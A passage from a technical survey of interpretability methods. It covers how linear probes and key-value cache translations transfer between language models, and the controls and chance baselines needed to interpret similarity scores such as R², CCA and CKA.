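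The sentiment probe performed almost as well after the move and clearly beat the word counts. Using the moved probes to choose the safest of eight candidate replies to each prompt also reduced the share of harmful prompts with which Mistral complied from 73.8% to 58.4%. The practical advantage over retraining is less clear, because the labels describe texts, so anyone who still has Qwen's labelled texts can run them through Mistral and fit a new probe.

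Jailbreaking transferred worst, scoring only 0.669 on Mistral with its own probe in the set. When Lee and Kondor removed that probe and approximated its direction from the other ten, the score rose to 0.922. They attribute this to the overlap between jailbreaking and other concepts such as toxicity. Mistral evidently contained information that separates jailbreaks from other prompts, so the low score reflects a failure of the probe or the map.

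Sentiment, by contrast, fell to 0.490 without its own probe, because the safety probes read almost nothing along its direction. A regression between the full activations of the two models still transferred the sentiment probe at 0.972. The texts used to fit the regression also mattered. When Lee and Kondor fitted it on film reviews alone for a transfer to a smaller Qwen model, sentiment reached 0.966, but toxicity reached only 0.596 and jailbreaking 0.523, presumably because film reviews rarely vary in those two respects.

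Lee and Kondor compute the fraction of a probe's squared length that lies in the span of the existing set of probes, to flag gaps in coverage before anyone relies on the moved probe. Across 18 concepts, this fraction correlated with the score on Mistral at 0.80, though jailbreaking shows that it is an imperfect guide. It also has a theoretical weakness because it depends on lengths and angles, so a change of coordinates can change it unless the probe's direction lies entirely within the span. A low value suggests a gap in the set of probes, but is little evidence about what the second network contains.

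### What the network supplies and what the probe learns

If "Sally" nearly always follows "Aunt" in the data, the probe on keys for the property "the previous token was *Aunt*" can succeed by learning to recognise "Sally". Testing on held-out passages from the same source won't expose this, because "Sally" follows "Aunt" there too. The test set needs "Sally" after other words, and other names after "Aunt".

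Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how much a change of context can cost. Suppose that a probe learns to tell squares from circles using red shapes and then has to classify blue ones. Under mild assumptions, its error rate is approximately

Φ(−α‖u‖ / 2σ)

where u is the difference between the average blue square and the average blue circle, σ is the spread of the probe's scores within each blue class, and α is the cosine between the square–circle directions for red and blue shapes. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ‖u‖/2σ is 2, the error is about 2% when the two directions coincide, 16% when α is 0.5, and 50% when they are at right angles. Two networks could therefore score equally well on familiar contexts and very differently on new ones.

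Hewitt and Liang proposed another check, the control task, in 2019. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to parts of speech. Every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it throughout the data, so "walk" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A change of coordinates affects neither accuracy, because both probes can adjust their weights to compensate.

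Shuffling the labels between individual examples is a similar but weaker control. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports such a test on 13 language models, with probes that sorted the evidence supplied for a question into three classes. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones, almost exactly chance. But no probe can predict shuffled labels on new examples, however much it memorises, so this result mainly rules out mistakes such as test data leaking into training. It can't show whether the probe relied on a shortcut.

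A good control preserves the shortcut that a probe is most likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes separate successful hidden states from failed ones. Success rates differ by position in the text, so a probe could score above chance by inferring position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and such a probe would do just as well on this control. All 50 real probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

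Selectivity can be hard to interpret. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks it during the training of two language models. For two grammatical properties, the length and depth of the links between words in a sentence, selectivity rose steadily but stayed negative throughout. The networks had the information, but word identity is so easy to read that random tags attached to words were easier to predict than the real labels. For tasks where the test set contained only unseen word sequences, the control probe did worse than guessing the average, which pushed selectivity above the probe's score on the real task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how language models count characters, uses no control tasks and tests its linear probes only on words absent from training. Selectivity is most useful for comparing two networks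 on the same task with the same split of the data.

### Untrained networks and raw text

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomised copies. When predicting the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. When predicting parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the copies.

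The right control depends on which parts of the network the experimenter randomises. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) includes randomised versions with and without the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input. Keeping the embeddings isolates what the later layers add. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* keeps them in Pythia-160m and probes for the latitude and longitude of named places. A linear probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% after random layers and rose slightly after the trained layers. Most of the geographic information a linear probe can read from this model is therefore available before any attention takes place.

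Newer models show a similar baseline with random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for individual features, rather than trained probes, in Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B. The scores were 0.76 to 0.84 with trained weights and 0.60 to 0.68 with random ones. The paper attributes the amount by which the random-weight scores exceed 0.5 to similarities between input embeddings that survive random layers.

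If a probe also scores high on an untrained network, the information is just as available in the trained one, but training explains less of why it is there. If probes on two trained networks both reach 0.85 and probes on untrained copies reach 0.80, most of what the trained networks share comes from the text and the architecture rather than from training.

A word-count classifier on the raw text gives another baseline. In the table above, it beat the moved probes on jailbreaking and moderation, so those tasks hardly required a network. Standard test sets can also inflate word-count scores. When Lee and Kondor balanced the vocabulary of toxic and harmless texts, the word-count classifier fell from 0.904 to 0.706, while a probe moved to a smaller Qwen model fell from 0.951 to 0.852. For jailbreaking, they tried removing every test example that contained one of the 50 most predictive words,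 but no jailbreaks were left.

### What equal accuracy licenses

Suppose that linear probes on the keys of two networks detect whether the previous token was *Aunt* with 95% accuracy, on held-out text where "Aunt" and "Sally" don't reliably occur together. Suppose also that the controls score far lower on both networks. Then a linear probe can read this property from the keys of both networks about equally well, on inputs like those in the test.

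Two equally accurate probes can disagree on individual inputs. If two yes-or-no probes are each right 90% of the time, they may agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of inputs, depending on how many of their mistakes they share. If the keys differed only in their coordinates, well-fitted probes would agree on almost every input. Frequent disagreement between such probes would therefore be evidence against that explanation, even if their accuracies were equal.

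Being able to read a property from both networks also doesn't show that either one uses it. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, trained a reader that recovered 75% to 100% of the answers from a model's stored keys and values, while the unmodified model recovered at most 6%. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes that similarity measures based on linear readout were not designed to establish that two systems share a mechanism.

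## Mapping one network's keys and activations onto another's

Fitting a map between two networks' activations is a broader test than a probe, which tests for one named property at a time. If a linear map turns one network's keys into the other's, then a linear probe on the first network can read anything that a linear probe can read from the second. Lee and Kondor's regression from Mistral to Qwen covered only the directions that their probes used. Several later studies fit maps to reproduce whole keys, values or residual-stream vectors.

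### Fitting and testing a map

The experimenter runs both networks on the same text and records an activation from each at every token. This gives two tables with one row per token, X for the source network and Y for the target. The rows line up only if both networks split the text into the same tokens, which is one reason why most studies compare models from the same family. The experimenter subtracts each column's average, fits a function that predicts the rows of Y from the rows of X, and measures the error on text that played no part in the fit. The usual score is

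R² = 1 − ‖Y − Ŷ‖² / ‖Y − Ȳ‖²

where Ŷ is the prediction and Ȳ is the average target activation. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that always predicts the average scores 0. On new text, a map can do worse than the average, which makes R² negative.

An orthogonal Procrustes fit allows only rotations and reflections:

R* = the R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖², subject to RᵀR = I

Expanding the square leaves one term that depends on R, so the best R maximises the trace of RᵀXᵀY. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries, then R* = UVᵀ. Since R* preserves every length and angle, a good fit means that the two sets of activations have the same geometry apart from a rotation or reflection. In 64 dimensions, the fit can adjust 2,016 independent angles.

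Ridge regression allows any linear map but penalises large weights:

W* = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

The constant λ sets the penalty's strength and keeps the solution stable when columns of X nearly duplicate each other. X and Y can have different numbers of columns. A ridge map can stretch some directions, shrink others and discard the rest. The map also works in one direction only. If the source holds more information than the target, the map from source to target may fit well while the reverse map fits badly.

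In the earlier example, a change of coordinates turned the keys (3, 1) and (1, −3) into (1, 1) and (2, −3) without affecting attention. A linear map reproduces the new keys exactly. The best rotation leaves a squared error of about 23% of the new keys' total squared length, because it cannot change the lengths of the keys. But two keys in two dimensions are too few for a test, since a linear map can turn these two keys into any other pair.

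A map between two networks should allow for differences in coordinates and no others. Residual stream coordinates can differ by a rotation. Key coordinates in a plain attention head can differ by any invertible matrix, so a Procrustes fit is too strict. Key coordinates in a head with rotary encoding can differ only by one rotation and one scaling in each plane, so an unrestricted ridge map is too lenient and can fit well between two heads that differ in more than their coordinates.

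### Translating keys within a model family

While a language model reads a prompt, it stores every token's keys and values in a key-value cache so that later tokens can attend to them. Another model can't use this cache directly, so a service that switches models mid-conversation normally has the new model process the whole conversation from the start. In *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, a study from NVIDIA, Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026) tested whether linear maps could convert the cache instead.

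Heo and colleagues paired models within the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 families. The models in each pair differed in size and depth, but both had eight key-value heads per layer with 128 dimensions each. For every head in the target model, they fitted one ridge map for keys and another for values. They calibrated the maps on about 128,000 tokens, taking every fourth token from 500 web passages of 1,024 tokens each.

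The cache holds keys that rotary encoding has rotated according to their positions. Heo and colleagues undid this rotation, which is exact because the positions are known, and fitted the map to the unrotated keys. They then applied the target model's own rotation to the predicted keys. On short texts, maps fitted directly to rotated keys worked equally well, but their weights depend on the positions in the calibration text. For a map fitted without positions, omitting the final rotation reduced the accuracy of Qwen3 32B on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 78% to 26%, where guessing gives 25%.

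For the map from Qwen3 14B to Qwen3 32B, the best single source layer explained an average of 56% of the variance in the target's keys and 32% in its values on the calibration text. These figures rose to 79% and 65% with eight source layers, and to 85% and 76% with all source layers. On text from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the eight-layer map still explained 75% of the variance in keys and 56% in values.

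The improvement from adding layers is consistent with one of the three ways in which keys can differ, since the two models may divide similar work differently among their layers. But the larger map also has more weights, which could itself improve the fit. With eight source layers, it predicts each target head from 64 source heads, using about a million weights for that head's keys alone. A good fit shows that the source heads jointly contain much of what the target head encodes, but it doesn't identify a single source head that corresponds to it.

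Heo and colleagues then had each target model answer questions using the translated cache. On five benchmarks, they measured retention, which is the target's accuracy with the translated cache as a percentage of its normal accuracy. The adjusted average in the table counts guessing as 0% and the target's normal accuracy as 100%. GSM8K consists of math word problems that the model solves in writing.

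| Source and target | Source layers per target layer | Average retention | Adjusted for guessing | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 8 | 97.6% | 96.3% | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 8B to 32B | 12 | 87.5% | 80.7% | 95.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 20 | 72.8% | 62.9% | 94.4% | 18.2% |
| Ministral 3 3B to 8B | all 26 | 76.2% | 65.9% | 93.3% | 36.6% |
| Ministral 3 3B to 14B | 20 | 44.2% | 14.7% | 68.0% | 3.2% |
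| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 12 | 41.6% | 11.1% | 58.7% | 1.6% |

How much accuracy a model keeps depends heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.1 70B kept 94% of its HellaSwag accuracy but only 18% of its GSM8K accuracy, so a translation good enough for choosing a continuation may be useless for sustained reasoning. Heo and colleagues used the benchmarks in the table to help choose the number of source layers, but the pattern also held on three benchmarks they had not used for this choice. On those three, the first four pairs kept at least 96% of their accuracy on average, and the last two kept 59% and 64%.

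High retention also doesn't mean that the translated cache contains what the target model would have computed itself. Llama 3.1 8B alone scored 65.0% on MMLU and 56.1% on GSM8K. With the 8B model's translated cache, the 70B model scored 57.8% and 14.8%, worse than the smaller model alone. Even in the best pair, Qwen3 32B with a translated cache did slightly worse than Qwen3 14B alone on three of the five benchmarks. The translation evidently preserves much of the smaller model's ability, but these results don't show that it recovers anything the larger model would have added.

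### Why a good fit can still fail

Heo and colleagues found that a map's R² on the calibration text did not predict its HellaSwag retention. Across the six pairs, tested in both directions, the correlation was −0.20. The maps from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B and from Ministral 3B to 8B both had a key R² of 0.84 and retained more than 90% on HellaSwag. In the reverse direction, the Ministral map retained 93% and the Llama map only 37%.

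R² weights errors in all directions equally, but an error in a predicted key can change a head's attention only if it has a component along the queries. Suppose that all the queries in a two-dimensional head lie along the first axis, and that the true key at "Sally" is (3, 1). The predicted keys (3, 4) and (6, 1) are equally far from it, but (3, 4) gives the correct score for every query, while (6, 1) doubles every score. Errors in values also matter unequally, because an error at a token that receives almost no attention barely affects the output.

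Heo and colleagues therefore compared attention outputs. For each head, they computed the weighted sum of values from the translated cache and from the target's own cache, then took the cosine between the two sums. The average cosine correlated with HellaSwag retention at +0.57. This is better than R², but the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 12 evaluations, several of which share a model. Even if the evaluations were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.86.

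A more basic problem with the failed Ministral pairs was that their linear maps did not work on text unlike the calibration text. Heo and colleagues tested this on four pairs, and then replaced each ridge map with a small neural network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. They trained the network on the same calibration text to minimise the same squared error in keys and values. The table gives key R² and retention on HellaSwag.

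| Source and target | Key R², ridge | Key R², neural network | Retention, ridge | Retention, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Ministral 3 3B to 8B | −0.10 | 0.67 | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B to 14B | −7.81 | −0.19 | 68.0% | 92.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | −3.22 | −0.14 | 58.7% | 95.5% |

The second row is good evidence that many errors in keys are harmless. The ridge map predicted the keys slightly worse than always guessing their average would have (R² just below zero), yet the model kept 93% of its accuracy. In the last row, the neural network's R² was also below zero, and the model kept even more of its accuracy.

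Heo and colleagues attribute the neural network's gains of 24 and 37 percentage points to the direction of its errors. To measure this, they weighted each key error by how strongly the target's queries vary in the same direction. On the two failed pairs, the neural network's errors were much less concentrated in directions where the queries vary strongly, and the cosine between attention outputs rose by 0.41 and 0.48. But the errors also became much smaller. The squared error fell from 8.8 to 1.2 times the variance of the keys in the third row, and from 4.2 to 1.1 times in the fourth. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes, so it is too strong to conclude that the errors' direction matters and their size does not.

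The neural network's success shows that the 8B Ministral model's cache contained enough information for the 14B model to do nearly as well as usual on HellaSwag, even though a linear map fitted to web text could not extract that information. The failure of the linear maps was therefore poor evidence that the information was missing.

### From KV-Lingo to unrelated families

Castin and colleagues developed KV-Lingo, a two-stage method. The first stage fits a linear map for each layer in closed form, as with ridge regression. The second stage adjusts the maps by gradient descent until the target model's next-token probabilities from the translated cache resemble those from its own cache. Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, replicated the method with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B.

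Their first-stage maps from the 8B to the 4B model explained 80% of the variance in keys and 66% in values on held-out text, close to the 82% and 69% that Castin and colleagues reported. The reverse maps did about equally well. The linear relation between keys in Qwen3 models of different sizes is therefore reproducible and holds beyond the text used for fitting.

Kvedaras and Rasymas also checked whether heads with the same number corresponded in the two models. Same-numbered heads made up 0.237 of the matches, compared with 0.125 (one in eight) expected by chance. Head numbering is arbitrary, so the excess may mean that the two models were not trained fully independently, but it comes from a single run. Most matches were still between heads with different numbers.

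The second stage greatly reduced the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, from 0.322 to 0.056 when mapping from the 8B to the 4B model and from 0.162 to 0.039 in the other direction. After the first stage, the divergences in the two directions differed by a factor of two even though the maps' R² scores were almost identical, which agrees with Heo and colleagues' finding that R² is a poor guide to behaviour.

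A second experiment shows that a translation can preserve the gist of a text but lose particular facts. Kvedaras and Rasymas translated Kimi-VL's cache for use by Kimi-Linear. Kimi-VL stores compressed vectors in place of separate keys and values, and Kimi-Linear also keeps a running summary of the prompt. The researchers hid an access code in a long prompt and asked for it. After both stages of training, Kimi-Linear gave the exact code in 9 of 100 cases, though it got about 60% of the digits right. When they also supplied each token's identity, decoded from the first layer of Kimi-VL's cache, recall rose to 99 of 100. The other maps had not transmitted token identity precisely enough for exact recall, even though Kimi-Linear could answer many ordinary questions about the text.

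Heo and colleagues did not test closed-form maps across model families. In *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) trained more elaborate translators to map caches among Llama-3.2 3B, Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 4B. For each token, a small learned router chooses several translator networks and combines their outputs. Training also pushes the target model's later hidden states towards those it computes from its own cache. On average, the target models retained 95.0% of their accuracy on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and reached 120.6% of their score on questions whose answers appear in the text.

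The second figure is questionable as a measure of translation, because a perfect translation would leave the score at 100%. Lee and colleagues also trained translators from Llama to Llama itself, where a perfect translator would copy the cache unchanged. The score on questions with answers in the text rose from 0.44 to 0.53, so the translator must have added something useful that was not in Llama's own cache, perhaps a tendency to produce answers in the form that scores well on the test.

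### Why a trained or deep map is weaker evidence

A closed-form fit predicts the target's keys from the source's keys without using the target's outputs, so it isn't optimized to improve the target's answers. If it fits well on held-out text, most of the variance in the target's keys must be linearly predictable from the source's keys.

A map trained on output loss can lower that loss without translating one network's activations into the other's. It can suppress a recurring error in the target model, or add the same helpful vector to every prompt. Shen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer*, show that even linear maps can do this. They froze a large sender model and a small receiver model, then used task success as the reward to train linear maps that add the sender's hidden states to the receiver's.

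To find out where the gains came from, the researchers ran four controls. In two, they replaced the sender's states with ones that carried no information about the question, or with states from an unrelated question. In the other two, they trained the receiver to communicate with itself, or trained it with no sender at all. On chemistry questions, the full system did much better than all four controls. On GSM8K, the controls improved about as much as the full system, so the improvement there was not evidence that the receiver used information from the sender.

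In the self-communication control, the sender and the receiver are the same model. If the map W reads the same hidden state h that it modifies, the new state is h + Wh = (I + W)h. This is equivalent to adding a trainable layer inside the receiver, so its success is not evidence about similarity between networks.

A deep map raises a separate problem. In the extreme case, it could recover the original text from the source's cache and run its own copy of the target network on that text. It would then produce perfect keys from any source that preserved the text, however different the source's computation. Recovering the text is often realistic. Kvedaras and Rasymas decoded tokens from single cached layers using a linear map and a nearest-neighbour search over the vocabulary. Accuracy was typically between 50% and 80%, and at least 20% in the worst layer.

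Engineers have good reasons to use these methods anyway, since they want the target model to answer well. *CacheLink* (2026) starts with a ridge map and then corrects it towards what the receiving model uses. *BridgeKV* (2026) compares linear maps with several more flexible kinds and reports that simple linear layers worked reasonably well in early experiments. For a study of shared structure, the useful figure is how well the closed-form map performs before any such correction, because later improvement mixes better translation with whatever else the map learned in training.

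### Rotating one seed onto another

Models trained from different seeds can share the same architecture, unlike models of different sizes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared seeds using nine copies of Pythia-70m and a two-layer toy model with 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets. The study examined the residual stream, where a rotation is the natural map to try.

McCann trained sparse autoencoders, which learn feature dictionaries from activations. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present in an activation, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the features' directions. A dictionary trained on one Pythia seed failed on most layers of the others. The average R² of its reconstructions ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative in all the later layers. McCann then fitted a Procrustes rotation to align each of the other seeds'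 activations with the first seed's. With the rotation, the same dictionary reconstructed them with an R² of 0.85 to 0.99.

This is strong evidence that raw coordinates differ between seeds and that a rotation accounts for much of the difference. It is weaker evidence that the seeds have the same features, because good reconstruction doesn't require shared features. In the toy model, McCann gave a dictionary random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and it reconstructed the noise with an R² of 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation that lines up the directions of greatest variance could therefore restore most of the score without matching individual features.

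McCann also measured whether each feature responded to the same tokens in two seeds. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's strengths in the two seeds rose from between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards, depending on the layer. Most of the variation in individual features remained unmatched even after rotation.

Steering vectors, which are directions added to a network's activations to change its behaviour, transferred unevenly. In the toy model, where the seeds in this test shared their input and output weights, a vector for bracket depth worked almost equally well in other seeds. A vector that suppressed the model's signal for invalid sequences needed about four times the strength in other seeds. A third vector reduced accuracy in other seeds at a strength that had no effect in its own.

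In Pythia, all three of McCann's vectors changed the outputs of other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the seed they came from. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the measure was KL divergence, which is never negative and so can't show that the outputs changed in the opposite direction. A vector with no meaning in the new coordinates might simply disrupt the network. Rotating the vectors first should help if the rotation account is right. McCann predicts this improvement in a companion post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, but reports no measurement of it.

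McCann also used the toy model to compare directly how seeds use their components. One seed served as the reference, and McCann trained four others with the reference's input and output weights frozen in place. The five networks behaved almost identically. McCann aligned the four networks' weights with the reference's, replaced the output of each of ten components with its average, and recorded how much the loss rose. The effects predicted from the reference seed correlated with the measured effects in the other seeds at only 0.52 to 0.69.

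Correlations over ten components are imprecise, and a better alignment of the weights might raise them. But every pair fell far short of 0.99, the standard for a match that McCann had set in advance. So two networks' residual streams can be related by a rotation even when there are real differences in which components matter.

### Can the columns match if the rotation is random?

McCann trained a separate dictionary on each Pythia seed and compared the decoder columns without rotating them. In the intermediate layers, at least 99% of the features had a counterpart in another seed's dictionary with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. This is hard to reconcile with McCann's other conclusion that the rotation between two seeds is indistinguishable from one drawn uniformly at random.

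A random rotation in 512 dimensions makes a direction nearly perpendicular to its original, with a typical absolute cosine of about 0.04. If one seed's features were a randomly rotated copy of the other's, their dictionary columns should match only by chance. A dictionary with eight features per dimension has 4,096 columns, and the best match among that many unrelated columns would have a cosine of about 0.16 on average, far below 0.9.

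McCann explains the conflict by saying that the decoder columns agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. This doesn't resolve it, because a decoder has to rebuild activations in its own seed's coordinates. If the activations are rotated, the columns that rebuild them should be rotated too.

McCann does not report whether the dictionaries started from the same random columns. If they did, they could match closely without having found the same features, because sparse autoencoders can reconstruct activations well even when their columns stay close to their starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give a reason to suspect that a common start contributed to the match. They trained dictionaries on one layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starts, and only 30% of the features were shared. Their dictionaries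 were much larger than McCann's, but it would still be odd for dictionaries of two different networks to agree far better than two dictionaries of the same network. Repeating McCann's comparison with independent starting columns would show whether the match depends on a common start.

If the matching columns are an artefact, the evidence for a rotation is unaffected. The claim that the rotation is uniformly random needs more support, though. One of McCann's tests measures its distance from the identity matrix, which satisfies

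‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where d is the number of dimensions and tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. When that sum is near zero, the distance is close to √(2d), or 32 for Pythia-70m. McCann's average was 31.99. Another test found that the eigenvalues of R were spread around the unit circle in the way expected of a random rotation.

Some highly ordered matrices would pass both tests. For example, a matrix that shifts all 512 coordinates by one place and moves the last to the front has a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann separately ruled out matrices close to a reordering of coordinates, but not every other kind of structure. The distances do show that the rotation leaves very few directions in place. If it kept even ten of the 512 fixed and scrambled the rest, the distance would be about 31.7, below nearly all the values McCann found. A small set of common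 directions therefore can't explain the matching columns either.

### Heads in one model also predict each other

Heads within a single model predict one another's keys nearly as well as translation between networks does, so the R² scores for translated keys are less impressive than they look. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports regressions that predict one head's keys from those of other heads in the same or an earlier layer, fitted on about 30,000 tokens of web text per model. The models included Llama-3.1 8B, Falcon3-10B and OLMo-2-7B. In Llama, a single other head typically explained about half of the variance in a head's keys. The three best predictors explained an average of 71%, and the five best explained 76%.

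Heo and colleagues reached 79% between Qwen3 14B and 32B, using 64 source heads to predict each target head. The two studies used different models and texts, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But if a few heads can predict another head in the same network this well, a similar score between networks is no reason to think that any two heads have the same function.

One head's keys can be predicted from those of another head in the same layer because both heads read the same residual stream. The regression works well if their key matrices read overlapping directions, or if the directions they read tend to vary together. Training produces this predictability. In Llama with random weights, one head's keys explained on average less than 5% of the variance in another's. During the training of OLMo-2, the directions read by different key matrices in the same layer overlapped more and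 more, while those read by value matrices stayed nearly separate.

Two heads can attend to different tokens even if one's keys can be predicted perfectly from the other's, because attention also depends on the queries. In grouped-query attention, for example, heads share the same keys, but one might attend to the name that followed "Aunt" and another to the most recent verb.

The unexplained part of the keys can matter too. The study used these regressions to save memory by storing only some heads' keys and values and reconstructing the rest. Halving the cache this way reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks by 4.5 percentage points for Falcon3-10B, 5.5 for Qwen3-32B and 9.9 for Llama-3.1 8B. Reconstructing keys did less damage than reconstructing values.

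A high R² is not enough to show convincingly that heads in two networks match. The proposed partner should also predict the target head's keys clearly better than other heads do, including other heads in the target's own network. The map should be limited to coordinate changes that leave attention unchanged, and the translated keys should produce the right attention pattern when combined with the target's own queries. A regression that pools dozens of heads across many layers can't provide this evidence.

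## How much similarity chance alone produces

Like R², most similarity scores need a baseline because they are above zero even for unrelated activations. The null baseline is a measure's score when the relationship being tested is absent. It depends on the measure, the numbers of dimensions and inputs, and how many comparisons a researcher makes before reporting the best one.

### Four scores and what they ignore

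Let X and Y again hold two networks' activations on the same n inputs, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the pair of directions, one in each network, along which the activations correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations to give a similarity score. Any invertible linear change of coordinates in either network leaves the score unchanged.

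Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced, starts from each network's table of dot products between every two inputs. The score is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

It ignores rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, but not stretching along some directions only.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the dissimilarity between each pair of inputs within each network, then computes the rank correlation between the two networks' lists of dissimilarities. If dissimilarity is Euclidean distance, the score is unaffected by rotation, uniform rescaling or any other change that preserves the order of the distances. Many researchers instead use one minus the correlation between the entries of the two inputs' vectors, in which case a rotation can change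 the score.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the fraction of an input's k nearest other inputs that are the same in both networks, averaged over all inputs. Changes in distance affect it only if they change which inputs are among the k nearest.

For the keys of a plain attention head, CCA is the only one of the four measures that is unaffected by all the linear coordinate changes that leave attention unchanged. The other three can give low scores to two heads that compute the same thing. They are better suited to the residual stream, where the coordinates are arbitrary only up to a rotation.

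The scores can also differ on how similar networks are when only their seeds differ. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), a weighted version of CCA makes such networks look quite dissimilar, while CKA can distinguish layer 7 of a second network from layers 4 and 10 of the first. But CKA depends mainly on the few directions along which activations vary most. Deleting almost all of a layer's other directions lowered CKA less than switching to another seed did. A high CKA is therefore weak evidence about any property that a network encodes in a low-variance direction.

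### Why unrelated activations score above zero

In d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed unit vector and a random one averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.125 in 64 dimensions. The cosine is the random vector's coordinate along the fixed one. The random vector's squared coordinates add up to 1, and no direction is special, so each squared coordinate averages 1/d.

The same reasoning gives the chance level for regression. Subtracting the average from n target values leaves a vector in an (n − 1)-dimensional space. Regression on d features captures the part of this vector that lies in a d-dimensional subspace. If the features are unrelated to the target, that part contains on average d/(n − 1) of the vector's squared length, which is the expected R². With 128 features and 1,000 inputs, a regression on noise explains on average 128/999, or 12.8%, of the variance in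 the data used to fit it. On new inputs it would do worse than guessing the average, with an R² of about −0.15.

This correction is small for the translated keys in the previous section. With 8,192 features and about 128,000 tokens, chance would account for roughly 6 of the 79 percentage points that Heo and colleagues' eight-layer map explained. Chance would perhaps account for somewhat more, because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

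For CCA, the squared correlations between unrelated activations also average d/(n − 1). The strongest pair of directions is much more strongly correlated than average. With 128 dimensions in each network and 1,000 inputs, its correlation would be about 0.67.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA when the inputs of one network are in random order:

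average CKA = √(P_X P_Y) / (n − 1)

P is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along a network's principal directions. It measures the effective number of dimensions. If 128 directions have equal variance, P is 128 and chance CKA is again 0.128. If four directions share nearly all the variance equally, as can roughly happen with keys, P is about 4 and chance CKA is 0.004.

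The nearest-neighbour overlap expected by chance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. If two networks are unrelated, each of a token's k nearest neighbours in one network has probability k/(n − 1) of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of tokens. The expected overlap is therefore also k/(n − 1).

The table gives the chance levels for 128 dimensions, 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours.

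| Score | Chance level | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two directions | 0, with standard deviation 1/√d | 0 ± 0.088 |
| R² of a regression, on the data used to fit it | d/(n − 1) | 0.128 |
| Average squared canonical correlation | d/(n − 1) | 0.128 |
| CKA | √(P_X P_Y)/(n − 1) | up to 0.128 |
| RSA | about 0 | about 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | k/(n − 1) | 0.010 |

Width can also exaggerate a real similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) analyses two sets of random vectors that share part of their signal. As the number of dimensions grows with the number of inputs fixed, CKA tends to 1, however weak the shared signal is. This happens because the vectors within each set become almost perpendicular and almost equal in length, so both tables of dot products approach the same pattern, with equal entries on the diagonal and zeros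 elsewhere.

### Choosing the best of many matches

Researchers often compare a head with many candidates and report the best match. The best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. If M chance scores have mean μ, and their upper tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

expected maximum ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M)

for some constant C. Gröger and colleagues prove this without assuming that the scores are independent.

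Suppose two networks have 144 heads each, and a researcher summarises every head by one direction in 64 dimensions. If the directions are random, a head's best match in the other network has an expected cosine of about 0.33. The best match among all 20,736 pairs has a cosine of almost 0.5. Real heads resemble one another, which reduces the effective number of comparisons.

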